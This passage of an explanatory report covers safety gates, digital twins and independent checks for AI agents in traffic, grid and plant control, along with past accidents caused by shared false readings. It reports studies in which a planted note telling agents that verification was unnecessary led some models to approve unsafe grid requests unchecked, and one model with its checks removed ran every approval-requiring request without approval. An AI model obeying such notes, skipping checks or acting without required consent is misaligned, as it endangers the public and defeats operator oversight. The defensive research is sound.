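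*MARVEL* (Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues, 2023) developed the policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and adjusts itself towards those that earn a higher score. The score rewarded low speed limits in congestion, gradual slowing ahead of a queue, and high limits in free-flowing traffic. Zhang and colleagues trained the policy on a simulated seven-mile stretch with eight gantries, all using the same policy. Each gantry received the speed and density of nearby traffic and the limit that the next gantry ahead was due to show. Zhang and colleagues assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs. They then tested the policy on a simulated 17-mile stretch with 34 gantries.

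From 1 January 2024 the policy ran on live sensor data without controlling the signs, and the team adjusted its mask and guards until they were satisfied with its behaviour. Each later version runs on live data at Vanderbilt University for about a month. Testers then connect it to the traffic centre's software and work through a checklist before TDOT puts it into service. The team had taken 16 releases through this process by December 2024.

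The policy's choices are subject to a mask and three corrective guards.

| Limit | When it applies | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-down mask | Before the policy chooses | Removes any limit more than 10 mph above that of the next gantry ahead | If the next gantry intends to show 40, the policy cannot choose 60 or 70 |
| Speed matching | The policy chooses 30, or chooses 70 in dense traffic | Substitutes the measured speed, rounded up to a multiple of 10, while respecting the step-down limit | The policy chooses 30, but traffic is moving at 46, so the sign shows 50 |
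| Maximum limit | The choice exceeds the maximum for that stretch | Lowers it to the maximum | 70 becomes 55 |
| Debounce | One gantry would show a higher limit than both its neighbours | Lowers it to the higher of the two | 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 50, 50 |

The maximum-limit guard is the simplest closest-command filter. If the limit is 55, the closest allowed command to 70 is 55.

The order of these corrections matters. The mask uses the limit planned for the gantry ahead, before the maximum-limit guard can lower it. Suppose staff cap one gantry at 40 mph for roadworks while traffic is light. In the published sequence, the policy could still choose 70 mph for the gantry before it, so drivers would face a 30 mph drop. A final check of the whole set of limits is therefore valuable, and the traffic centre's software does verify the limits before posting them.

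### How often the guards intervened

The system made 34,032,683 decisions between 8 March and 8 September 2024. At gantries with a maximum of 70 mph, the policy's output reached the signs unaltered in about 98% of decisions. Across all gantries, the share was 81.3% westbound and 87.4% eastbound.

The difference comes mostly from the maximum-limit guard. The team trained a single policy for gantries that could all show 70 mph, but some stretches have a maximum of 65 or 55. In light traffic the policy keeps choosing 70 there, and the guard keeps lowering it. These corrections are routine and don't suggest the policy misjudged the traffic. Six of the 34 westbound gantries, or 18%, have a lower maximum, and the guard altered 16.1% of westbound decisions. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports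 four such gantries eastbound, although the later paper reports six.

The guards intervened most in heavy traffic, which the signs were built to manage. At the 70 mph gantries, the unaltered share fell to 93.0% in the westbound morning peak and 86.5% in the eastbound afternoon peak, mostly because of speed matching. These peak figures are more informative than the all-day average, which includes many quiet hours when 70 is the obvious choice.

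These percentages don't measure how often the policy would have broken a rule on its own. They cover the policy and its mask as one unit, so a decision counts as unaltered even if the mask removed the policy's preferred option. An unaltered decision can also be a bad one, so CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* is wrong to call the figure "98% effectiveness".

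A better measure is how often drivers who were about to meet traffic slower than 30 mph had just passed a sign showing 30. Zhang and colleagues checked this with roadside cameras on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. The learned policy gave the warning in 88.6% of cases. The old rules, run on the same traffic without controlling the signs, would have given it in 74.4%. False warnings were about equally rare, at 1.6% and 1.7%. This is good evidence that the policy warns drivers better than the rules did on that stretch. But it still missed 11.4% of cases, and the guards could not catch those misses because showing 40 or 50 when drivers need 30 is often a permitted command.

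### What the crash figures can show

The paper's detailed figures are less impressive than its abstract, which reports that the system reduced the crash rate by 26%. Total crashes were almost unchanged, at 42.0 a month in the year before the signs came into use in June 2023 and 42.3 in the year after, although traffic grew by 6.6%. When the signs were showing a reduced limit, or would have been in the earlier year, crashes fell from 18.4 to 15.8 a month, or 14%. When they were showing the maximum, crashes rose from 23.6 to 26.5, or 12%. The 26% appears to be the sum of these two changes.

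Crashes might have risen more without the signs. TDOT (2025) found increases of about 19% and 9% on two nearby motorways over the same period. But the split between reduced and maximum limits is weak evidence that the signs worked, because the number of crashes in each group depends partly on how often the system lowers the limit. The numbers are also small enough that chance could explain a fall from about 221 crashes to 190. Random variation alone would produce a difference at least that large in roughly one comparison in eight. Secondary crashes, which happen in the aftermath of an earlier one, halved from 7.2 to 3.6 a month, which is much less likely to be due to chance.

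Even a real reduction could not be credited to the learned policy, because it controlled the signs for less than four months of their first year of use. TDOT also compared each phase of the project with the same months in earlier years. Primary crashes were 18% lower in the signs' first three months, before the AI system went live. They were 1% lower while the system used written rules and 16% lower under the learned policy. But the estimated cost of crashes rose by 14% in that last phase, which TDOT attributes mainly to more serious injuries. The official crash records are also incomplete. Over about five months, 36% of all crashes were recorded only by cameras on part of the road. Even so, the title of USDOT's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) credits the AI system with the 14% reduction.

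The strongest evidence on crashes is about the effect of the speed-limit and lane-control signs, regardless of which program sets them. Gu and Han (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, used other motorways around Nashville to estimate how many crashes there would have been without the signs. Rear-end crashes were 14.0% below that estimate. Secondary crashes fell from 213 in the two years before the signs to 174 in the two years after, a much smaller drop than the reported halving. Peak congestion now starts 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasts 30 to 60 minutes longer, which Gu and Han think is probably due to the system's cautious settings.

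None of this shows how many crashes the mask and guards prevented, because the policy never controlled the signs without them.

### What fixed limits let through

A fixed limit blocks only what someone has thought to encode. For example, a simple conflict monitor, which checks a traffic signal only for conflicting greens, misses a hazard called the yellow trap. A driver waiting to turn left sees their own light go yellow, assumes that oncoming drivers also have yellow, and turns in front of a car whose light is still green. The monitor does not react because each combination of lights is permitted and only the sequence is dangerous. The patent *Systems and Methods for Detecting Yellow Trap Sequences* covers monitors that can detect this sequence. An agent free to reorder a signal's phases might produce other dangerous sequences that no engineer has yet had a reason to forbid.

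Adding or tightening limits can make an agent less useful. On Interstate 24, the traffic centre requires posted limits to stay close to actual speeds so that motorists can understand them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out more exotic ways of smoothing stop-and-go traffic. The centre also requires the same limit in every lane. In a test with detailed camera data, separate limits for each lane would have raised the share of correct warnings from 94.0% to 96.1%, but also doubled false warnings from 0.8% to 1.6%.

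A series of permitted commands can also end in gridlock. On a single-track railway, an interlocking may safely admit two trains to adjacent sections from opposite directions, and each then needs the track the other occupies. They won't collide, but one has to reverse. On the road, permitted green lights can let cars into a street faster than they leave it, until the queue blocks the junction behind. The conflict monitor doesn't trip, because conflicting movements never had green at the same time.

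Diversions can go wrong in the same way. TDOT warns that a system may send drivers to a quiet route until it becomes congested, then send them back to the first one, and keep switching between the two. In an earlier traffic-management project, this oscillation was so severe that engineers had to correct it before they could evaluate the system. Each diversion is reasonable for the traffic at that moment, so an operator has to predict how the whole network will respond to catch the problem.

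## Simulating each command before it is carried out

A fixed limit usually protects one device or one location, so it can't catch a command whose harm appears elsewhere in the network. A runtime safety gate can catch some of these commands by simulating each one on a digital twin of the network before releasing it. The simulation has to start from the network's current state and finish before the command is due, unlike one used for testing before deployment.

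### From proposal to release

Suppose an agent in a grid control room proposes to open line 7. The agent has no login for the breaker, so it submits a typed command to the gate, with fixed fields such as the kind of action and the line number. The gate discards any command that doesn't fit the format or names equipment that doesn't exist. It then copies the latest estimate of the network's state, opens line 7 in the copy, and calculates the new flows. Finally, it uses fixed rules to check the result against the limits on each line and generator.

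If every value is within its limits, the gate releases the command. Otherwise it rejects the command and reports which limits the command would have broken, so the agent can try something else. The gate refers a command to a person when the calculation finds no solution, or when the operator always requires consent for that kind of command.

Conventional software can enforce the format and consent checks reliably, whichever model proposes the commands. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, placed such checks between language models and a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid. In 1,416 runs with four models, the software never ran a tool that was not on the permitted list, and never ran a tool that needed approval without it. When they removed the checks, one of the models carried out all 45 requests that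 needed approval, without getting approval for any of them. The tools that needed approval only ran forecasts and simulated line outages, so the models never controlled real equipment in the experiment.

Each approval in this system covers one exact command, works once and expires after five minutes by default, so an agent can't get approval for one line and use it for another. But the software cannot check whether the command is what the operator asked for. In three runs, the model requested approval for an outage of one line when the operator had asked for two, and the software passed the request on unchanged.

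### Power flow and the single-loss rule

Grid operators can't send electricity down a line of their choice. They decide which lines are in service and how much each generator produces, and the current then divides among the available paths according to physical laws. A power-flow calculation works out that division. For each point *i* in the network, it has to satisfy

*P*ᵢ = *V*ᵢ × Σⱼ *V*ⱼ × (*G*ᵢⱼ cos(*δ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ) + *B*ᵢⱼ sin(*δ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ))

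where *P*ᵢ is the power entering the network at that point, *V* is the voltage, *δ* is the phase angle (how far the alternating voltage runs ahead of a reference), and *G* and *B* describe the lines. A second equation of the same form covers reactive power, which helps to hold up the voltage. The solver adjusts the voltages and angles until the equations balance at every point.

A faster version, called DC power flow, treats all voltages as equal and ignores losses. The flow on a line is then

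flow = (*δ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ) ÷ *x*

where *x* is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current.

Suppose three lines connect a power station to a town that needs 150 MW, and each line can carry up to 110 MW. Lines 1 and 2 have the same reactance, and line 3 has twice as much. The voltage angle difference is the same across all three, so line 3 carries half as much power as each of the others.

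| Situation | Line 1 (MW) | Line 2 (MW) | Line 3 (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lines in service | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Line 1 fails | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Agent opens line 3 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| Agent opens line 3, then line 1 fails | 0 | 150 | 0 |

With all lines in service, the town keeps its supply if any one line fails. Grid operators call this the N-1 rule. In the version that continental Europe's grid operators used in 2006, no probable single failure was allowed to set off a cascade or cut off a significant amount of consumption, according to UCTE's *Final Report* on that year's European blackout.

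Opening line 3 breaks the N-1 rule even though it overloads nothing immediately. If line 1 then failed, line 2 would have to carry 150 MW, its relay would trip, and the town would lose power. A gate that checks only the immediate result would release the command. To apply the rule and reject the command, the gate must also simulate the loss of each remaining component.

The 2006 blackout began after dispatchers at the German grid operator E.ON Netz, using conventional systems without AI, twice skipped a calculation of this kind. On the evening of 4 November, they switched off a double 380 kV line so that a cruise ship could travel down the river Ems. They had calculated the immediate flows but only assumed that the grid could survive another loss. Later analysis showed that it could not, according to the Cambridge energy research group EPRG (2024).

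Half an hour later, a line to the neighbouring operator RWE was close to its limit. The E.ON dispatchers connected two busbars (conductors that join several lines at a substation) without first calculating the power flow. They expected the current on the line to fall by about 80 amperes, but UCTE later simulated the step and found that it raised the current by 67 amperes. The line tripped immediately, others followed, and the grid split into three parts. More than 15 million households lost power, according to Modern Power Systems.

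A simulation would have shown the dispatchers that the current would rise, but it might not have predicted the trip, because the relay at E.ON's end of the line was set to 3,000 amperes and the relay at RWE's end to 2,100. E.ON said its dispatchers did not know about the lower setting, although RWE had mentioned its settings by phone about 20 minutes earlier.

### TwinGridShield

In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) built a gate for grid agents and tested it on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test grid with 14 connection points, 5 generators and 20 lines and transformers. The test grid has no suitable line limits, so Rafy set each one at 135% of the line's normal flow or 25 MW, whichever was larger. A command could change a generator's output, open a line, cut part of the supply at one connection point, or do nothing. The gate used DC power flow to check that the grid would stay connected,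 that lines and generators would stay within their limits, and that supply cuts would not exceed a set amount.

A program, not an AI agent, chose the commands in the test at random. In 500 trials that represented an agent under attack, Rafy set the program to choose an unsafe command 84% of the time, and it produced 421 of them. With no gate, all 421 reached the simulated grid. A format check stopped none, because every command was correctly formed, and a filter that looked for suspicious phrases in the accompanying text let 210 through. TwinGridShield let none through. Because Rafy chose the 84% rate, it does not indicate how often a real agent under attack would propose an unsafe command.

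The finding of zero unsafe releases is also weaker evidence than it looks. Rafy labelled the commands using the same DC calculation, grid state, line limits and rules that the gate used to judge them, so the gate could have released a command labelled unsafe only if its program had a bug. The result shows that the program follows its own model, as Rafy acknowledges, but not that the model matches a real grid. Trashchenkov's benchmark missed a bug for much the same reason. Rafy's 95% confidence interval for unsafe releases, 0 to 0.76%, accounts for chance in which commands were tested but not for errors in the model.

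A second experiment, with 1,000 proposals, is more informative. Rafy changed the simulated grid that determined which commands were actually unsafe, but left the gate's model unchanged. In one version, the load at each point differed randomly from the gate's measurements. In the other, every line could carry less than the gate's model assumed.

| Largest error | Unsafe commands accepted with wrong loads | Unsafe commands accepted with overstated line ratings |
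|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

The load errors did less damage than the rating errors because some were too high and others too low, so they partly cancelled out, while the rating errors were all in the same direction. The rating errors are also realistic, since a line can safely carry less on a hot, still day, and a model with a single fixed rating would not account for this. These experiments did not cover deliberate tampering, and *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) notes that earlier studies of such gates had not corrupted the data that the agent and gate share.

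An operator can allow for uncertain ratings by giving the gate lower ones. If the ratings of the three lines to the town might be 20% too high, the gate would use 88 MW instead of 110. But the network would then fail the N-1 rule before the agent did anything, because losing line 1 would put 100 MW on line 2. The operator would have to run a generator nearer the town, which may cost more, or accept the risk. Rafy's gate never blocked a safe command in these experiments, but it had no such margin.

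TwinGridShield would also have released the command to open line 3, because it doesn't simulate further losses. DC power flow cannot detect voltage problems, so a gate for a real grid would need the full equations as well.

### Fixed calculations and model judgements

Language models are not a good substitute for a power-flow solver. Rojas and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to calculate the flows on a 118-bus grid without a solver, and it was wrong by an average of 99 MW per line. With a solver, the error was negligible. It is therefore sensible to let the model propose commands and use conventional software to predict their effects.

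*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) used this arrangement to repair simulated grids with overloaded lines, bad voltages or disconnected areas. A language model plans a set of actions, such as operating switches, using batteries or cutting supply. The system applies them to a sandbox, a separate copy of the grid, and runs a power-flow calculation. If the plan has not helped, the system restores the copy to its earlier state and asks for another plan. This undoes changes only in the copy, not in a real grid. Four of the six language models tested repaired every case, while the two smallest repaired 63% and 44%.

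Zhang and colleagues describe a numerical solver that predicts the results of Grid-Agent's commands, and they tested different language models only for planning. Rafy's classification of this safeguard as a language-model sandbox suggests that a language model predicts the results, which appears to be a mistake.

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, applied a similar loop to fault-tolerant control, which keeps a plant running after something breaks. They simulated mixing tanks and a chemical reactor with faults such as a failing pump or a stuck cooling valve. One language-model agent chooses a way back to a permitted operating state, and another chooses the pump, valve or temperature settings. A simulation predicts the outcome, and a validator checks it against interlocks and operating limits, mostly with fixed rules. If the validator rejects the plan, the agents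 receive the reasons and try again. If they run out of time, a conventional safety system takes over.

In the reactor tests, GPT-4.1-mini found an acceptable plan in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. Stronger models have since replaced both, so how the retries worked matters more than the success rates. With the stuck cooling valve, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in every run, usually after about two retries. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only 4 of 10 runs, and no run that started badly recovered through retries. The validator could block bad plans, but its feedback did not lead to an acceptable plan when the model repeatedly misinterpreted the fault.

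| System | What proposes the command | What predicts the result | What approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafy's TwinGridShield | Random program | DC power flow | Fixed limits |
| Zhang and colleagues' Grid-Agent | Language model | Full power flow | Check for remaining or new violations |
| Vyas and colleagues' plant controller | Two language-model agents | Plant simulation | Mostly fixed rules |
| *DreamGuard* (2026) | Language-model agent | Learned world model | Threshold on estimated risk |

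*DreamGuard* is a general safeguard for software agents, not one for infrastructure. Its learned world model could cover situations that nobody has written a simulator for, but it could also be wrong in ways that are as hard to anticipate as the agent's own errors. A deterministic check, which gives the same result for the same inputs, is easier to test and to investigate afterwards. But it can also repeat the same mistake every time, as a gate that used only E.ON's 3,000-ampere setting would have done.

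Another limitation, which Vyas and colleagues acknowledge, is that the plant simulation can only test a plan against faults that engineers have already modelled. If a pump failed in an unfamiliar way, the simulator would test the plan on a model that no longer matched the real plant.

### Time limits and sequences of commands

The gate has to finish while its prediction still applies. On the 14-bus grid, Rafy's gate took a median of 0.18 milliseconds per command. The agents were much slower, with Grid-Agent taking from under 6 to over 16 seconds to find a solution, depending on the model, and the plant controller taking 33 to 52 seconds per run on average. The agents may be fast enough to relieve a gradual overload, but a short circuit still needs a relay that acts in a fraction of a second.

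Applying the N-1 rule takes longer because the gate has to repeat the calculation for every possible loss. At 30 milliseconds per calculation, checking a network with 5,000 components would take 150 seconds on one processor or 3 seconds on fifty. The E.ON dispatchers connected the busbars about two minutes after RWE called for urgent action, so they probably had time to simulate that step with a single calculation.

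If a person takes four minutes to approve a command, the gate should simulate it again before release, because the flows may have changed. The gate also needs to account for other commands. In the three-line network, opening line 3 alone would leave 75 MW on each of the others, and opening line 1 alone would leave 100 MW on line 2, both within the 110 MW limit. If the gate checked both commands against the same starting state, without applying the N-1 rule, it would release both and put 150 MW on line 2. It should therefore check commands one at a time and include in its copy any released commands that the equipment has not yet carried out. Rafy tested only single commands.

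A gate can also be too strict when a grid is already overloaded and needs several commands to recover. In *SiLR*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared gates in 24 such scenarios on a small simulated grid, running each scenario five times per gate. When the gate released only commands that would clear every overload at once, the grid recovered in none of the 120 runs, because the gate blocked every first step.

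Another gate released a command if the total overload would not rise by more than 5%, and it recovered 96 of the 120 runs. Because it checked only the total, it could miss a serious problem on one line. Suppose two lines are each overloaded by 10 units, and a command would change the overloads to 19 and 0.1. The total would fall from 20 to 19.1, but one overload would nearly double. The most successful gate checked each line separately. It allowed no new overloads and let no existing one grow by more than about 5% in a single step. It recovered all 120 runs, and each check took at most 30 milliseconds.

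Even this rule allows harm to build up gradually. An overload that grew by 5% at each of eight steps would end up about 48% larger (1.05⁸ ≈ 1.48). The gate could prevent this by also comparing each result with the state at the start of the sequence.

### Why traffic and passengers are harder to predict

A power-flow solver can use physical laws to calculate how current will divide, but no physical law determines how many drivers will follow a sign. Suppose a traffic agent proposes a sign that directs drivers to a side road with room for 300 more vehicles an hour, and 1,000 vehicles an hour pass the sign. If 20% follow it, the side road can handle the extra 200. If 50% follow it, the extra 500 exceed the road's spare capacity, and a queue grows by 200 vehicles an hour. The gate needs that percentage before it can calculate the queue. The team behind the learned speed limits on Interstate 24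 had to make a similar guess about how many drivers would obey the signs.

The gate could instead simulate a range of response rates, say from 10% to 60%, and release the command only if the side road can handle all of them. It would reject this diversion but allow one shown to 500 vehicles an hour, because even at 60% only 300 would turn off. This is safer than relying on one estimate, but it rules out some diversions that would have worked. The range may also be wrong, especially during an evacuation or a major event. If the gate uses the simulator that engineers used to train the agent, it could share the agent's errors about how drivers behave.

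Without a reliable simulator, a gate may only be able to check that numbers have the right format and fall within a plausible range. Rojas and colleagues were limited to such checks when they used language models to forecast wind power. In one setup, GPT-5.4's 48-hour forecasts were wrong by an average of 446 kW, for turbines that produce at most about 1,500 kW. A range check would miss most such errors, just as it would miss a 40-second green light at a junction that needed 20 seconds.

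Railways are only partly predictable. Trains stay on known tracks and obey signals, so a gate could work out whether a proposed dispatching order would leave two trains facing each other on a single track. It would have more trouble predicting how many passengers would crowd onto another platform after a cancellation, because some would wait, some would change route and some would leave the station. The gate could automatically reject an order that would bring two trains head to head, but it should refer a cancellation to a dispatcher who can see the platforms.

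## When the agent and its safeguards rely on the same wrong data

A gate can calculate correctly and still approve a dangerous command if it starts from false data. Suppose a water tank is 95% full but its level sensor is stuck at 60%. An agent asks to run the pump for another hour, which would add 15%. The gate simulates the command, predicts a level of 75% and approves it, and the tank overflows. A better agent or a more accurate simulator would make no difference, because both would still start from 60%.

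In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Qianxue Xia calls this a shared-evidence failure, in which the gate approves an unsafe command because it relies on the same wrong data as the agent. The provenance of a piece of evidence is the set of measurement channels and records it depends on. In the tank example, the agent's evidence and the gate's have the same provenance, so the operator can't use their agreement to confirm the water level. The gate may still catch the agent's arithmetic errors. Accurate records matter as much as accurate sensors. Rafy's TwinGridShield, for example, accepted unsafe commands because its line ratings were too high.

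### Three accidents in conventional automation

Official investigators have traced several serious accidents to a control system and its safeguards relying on the same false reading. None of the three systems described here used a learned model.

Washington's Metrorail detects trains with track circuits. A transmitter sends a signal through the rails of each block of track to a receiver at the other end. When a train enters the block, its wheels divert the signal, and the control system registers the block as occupied. A broken wire would also stop the signal, so that kind of fault only delays trains. But on 22 June 2009, a fault near Fort Totten station made an occupied block appear vacant. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) that the circuit's electronics had produced a stray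 signal, which the receiver accepted as the real one.

The control system sends speed commands only to blocks that register as occupied, so the train in the faulty block lost its commands and stopped. The system then treated the track as clear for the train behind, which was running automatically, and commanded it to go 55 mph. The command stayed at 55 mph until the trains collided less than a minute later. The collision killed nine people, including the driver of the second train, who had applied the emergency brake too late. Emergency services took 52 people to hospital.

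The control centre could not act as an independent check, because its screens used the same track-circuit data. The block had failed to detect almost every train in the five days since a crew replaced a part, but most trains had rolled on into the next block, which did detect them. The alarms cleared automatically and were mixed in with about 8,000 other track-circuit alarms a week. The system calculated speeds from current readings alone, so a train could disappear from the data mid-line without the system stopping the train behind it. The NTSB urged Metrorail to analyse the readings in real time and raise an alert whenever a train disappeared. Metrorail had developed a better circuit test after two near-collisions in 2005, but none of the technicians investigators interviewed knew about it.

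The gas network in the Merrimack Valley, Massachusetts, had 14 regulator stations. Each contained two regulators, valves that reduce the pressure of the incoming gas, so that the second could hold the pressure down if the first failed. Each regulator measured the pressure in the main through a small pipe called a sensing line, and opened wider when the pressure fell. On 13 September 2018, a crew cut off an old cast-iron main that a plastic one had replaced. At one station, both sensing lines still ran to the old main. As the pressure in that main fell, both regulators opened fully and let gas from a supply at about 75 pounds per square inch into a network designed for about 0.5, according to the NTSB's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019).

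The fires and explosions killed one person, sent 22 to hospital and damaged 131 buildings. The company cut off gas to 10,894 customers, and most of those in the affected towns waited three months to get it back.

The second regulator protected the network against a mechanical fault in the first, but not against a false reading that reached both. An industry code already called for designs that would prevent any single incident, such as a vehicle strike, from disabling both the regulator and its backup. The company's work plans for the new main omitted the sensing lines, whose locations were spread across several sets of records, some kept in technicians' vehicles. A formal study of how each part could fail would have revealed the danger, according to GlobalSpec's *Gas line project was 'done wrong' and led to disaster* (2019).

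Pressure sensors elsewhere in the network gave correct readings, and the first alarm reached the control room at 4.04 p.m., within minutes of the surge. But the controllers could not operate the valves remotely, so a technician had to go to the station, and closed off the regulators at about 4.30. The company later installed a high-pressure network with a separate regulator at each customer's meter, so one false reading at a station is now unlikely to endanger many homes.

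At the Taum Sauk hydroelectric plant in Missouri, pumps filled a hilltop reservoir that had no spillway, so the operator relied on instruments to prevent an overflow. *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006) describes how the main ones failed. These were pressure sensors deep in the reservoir that measured the weight of the water above them. They hung in plastic pipes that engineers had not bolted to the reservoir's face, because bolts would have pierced a new liner. The flow from the pumps probably pushed the pipes sideways, which pulled the sensors upward and made them read too low.

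Staff noticed the movement in October 2005 and lowered the pumps' shutoff level by two feet. That might have been enough if the error had stayed the same, but the pipes kept moving. Early on 14 December an operator stopped the last pump by hand, just before it would have shut off automatically. The operator and the automatic shutoff relied on the same false reading, which was 1,593.7 feet above sea level when water was already flowing over the lowest part of the wall, at 1,597.0 feet.

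Two backup probes should have stopped the pumps when water touched them, but both hung higher than the lowest part of the wall. King, Calcagno and colleagues (2006), in *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach*, estimate that the water reached the lower probe. But staff had changed the program to stop the pumps only after both probes had been wet for 60 seconds. Accounts differ on why the probes were so high. The state Highway Patrol found that employees raised them to store more water and generate more electricity, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *Ameren moved sensors on Taum Sauk reservoir* (2007). Hendron and colleagues received no explanation, although a company email from October 2005 mentions avoiding false alarms from waves.

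The reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes. More than a billion gallons of water swept away a park caretaker's house and injured the family of five, but killed nobody, according to Courthouse News.

A pressure gauge in the power station could have exposed the error. It was less precise than the reservoir sensors and could be used to check them only when the pumps and turbines were idle, but on the previous morning it had indicated a level 4.2 feet higher than they did. King and colleagues point out another clue from late on 13 December, when both pumps ran for 20 minutes but the indicated level rose by about one foot instead of three. The control system recorded these figures but had no alarm for an implausible rate of rise.

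All three operators had data that contradicted the false reading, but none had an automatic way to use that data to stop the trains, gas or pumps.

### Independent meters on a simulated feeder

Xia tested ways to give a gate that ability, using a simulated power feeder with 123 connection points and 26 solar installations. Solar power raises the voltage on a feeder, so the operator caps how much each installation may export. In each test, the gate received a request from a group of installations for a higher cap and had to determine whether the voltage would stay at or below 1.05 times its nominal value.

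One simulation represented the true grid, but the gate had no access to it. The gate used a separate digital twin, whose state came from sensors, forecasts, records and data sent by the solar installations. Approving a request that was unsafe on the true grid counted as an error even if the twin showed it as safe. The 1,654 requests were deliberately difficult, and every safe one would have brought the voltage within 1% of the limit.

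With correct data, the ordinary gate approved 3% of unsafe requests and rejected 3% of safe ones. Xia then simulated an attacker who falsified the solar data to make the voltage appear lower, while keeping the data consistent enough to pass the standard error tests. For each request, the gate read independent evidence from up to four smart meters that the attacker did not control.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved with false solar data | Safe requests rejected with correct data |
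|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation and error tests | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with the limit lowered by 0.5% | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with the limit lowered by 1% | 22% | 100% |
| Second reading from the solar installations, compared with the estimate | 94% | 3% |
| Smart meters, compared with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Smart meters, used to recalculate the outcome | 3.2% | 21% |
| The same, plus a small trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

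Limits strict enough to give much protection also blocked most safe requests. Querying the solar installations again did not help, because the attacker could repeat the false values. The gate that used smart meters and a trial step worked far better, approving none of the 35 requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%.

### Three rules and a bound

Xia's first design rule is to verify the safety claim itself rather than the estimate behind it. Suppose the twin estimates the voltage at one point at 1.036 and predicts that the request will add 0.012. The request appears safe because the total is 1.048. But a smart meter at that point reads 1.041. The 0.005 gap could be meter error, so a gate that only compares the two readings would accept the estimate. A gate that adds the predicted rise to the meter reading gets 1.053 and rejects the request.

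Feeding the meter readings into the estimate instead works less well, because the false data dilute them. The four readings typically corrected only about 16% of the error that the attack had introduced. When both gates were tuned to reject safe requests equally often, this approach approved 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the direct check. Giving all the solar data much less weight reduced the 32% to about 10%, but an operator would have to know in advance which data to distrust.

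The second rule is to choose the meters and predict the command's effect using information that an attacker cannot change. Xia's gate reads the meters where it predicts the command will raise the voltage most. When it instead chose the points with the highest predicted voltage, false data could hide the most dangerous point, and the meter check approved 15% of unsafe requests, up from 3.2%.

The third rule is to test the twin with a small trial step when the records may be wrong. The gate carries out a quarter or half of the request and compares the measured change in voltage with the prediction. If half the request should add 0.006 but the meters show a rise of 0.010, the gate stops and refers the request to a person. A meter that always reads slightly low does not spoil the test, because the same error affects the readings before and after the step and cancels out.

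The meter check also gives a limit on how bad an undetected violation can be. Let *y* be a meter reading, *r* the predicted rise, *L* the voltage limit and *t* any tolerance the operator allows. The gate approves only if

*y* + *r* ≤ *L* + *t*

If the meter's error is *e*, the true voltage before the command is *y* − *e*. If the true rise exceeds the prediction by no more than *h*, the true voltage afterwards, *v*, must satisfy

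*v* ≤ *L* + *t* − *e* + *h*

For example, if the limit is 1.05 with no tolerance, the meter reads 0.003 too low (*e* = −0.003), and the prediction is 0.001 too small, the voltage can reach at most 1.054. This bound applies only at points where the gate reads a meter. It holds no matter how wrong the solar data are, as long as neither the meter nor the prediction depends on them.

Xia's original gate did not fully meet that condition. It used the solar installations' own reports to estimate how much more they could produce, so false reports could make the predicted rise too small. Attacks designed to exploit this got 87% of unsafe requests through. Xia then calculated the rise from the caps the operator had set, and the best attack found against the corrected gate got 20% through, compared with 78% for the gate that fed meter readings into the estimate. The 3.1% in the table is therefore too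 low for an attacker who knows how the gate works.

Wrong records were also hard to deal with, even without an attacker. The worst case was a solar installation recorded on the wrong phase (one of the feeder's three sets of wires). The ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests in these cases. The meter check alone reduced this to 28%, the trial step alone to 21%, and the two together to 12%. The meters helped less here because their phase labels came from the same faulty records.

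### Agents that checked for themselves

Xia also let language-model agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, decide on the requests. Their tools labelled the source of each result and could read the smart meters. The agents consulted the meters in 89% to 100% of cases, although Xia had expected them to fail in the same way as the ordinary gate. Given false solar data, they caused no violations in 174 unsafe requests, whereas a simple program that trusted the estimate caused a violation every time.

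This caution was easy to weaken. When the data included a note saying that verification was unnecessary, Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter, Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. With wrong phase records, Haiku caused four violations, Sonnet one and Opus none, in 23 unsafe requests each. With the checking rules in their instructions, Haiku caused one, Sonnet four and Opus two, but these changes could easily be due to chance.

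Xia then applied the independent gate to the decisions the agents had made without those instructions. The gate would have prevented seven of the eight violations and added none. The agents were also more cautious than necessary. For safe requests with correct data, they released only 68% to 76% of the power requested, while the trusting program behind the gate released 96%. With a good gate, an operator could therefore use a less cautious agent.

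In a final test, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate as a tool. Haiku did so in 93% of cases and Sonnet in all of them. Making the check compulsory did not reduce their violations, nearly all of which came from requests the gate had wrongly approved. For a program that never called the gate voluntarily, the compulsory check prevented all 72 violations, but it also blocked every safe request because the program never obtained approval. Compulsory checking is still sensible, because an operator can't assume that the next model will be as careful as these two. All the models came from one company, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the agents' checks.

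### What independence costs

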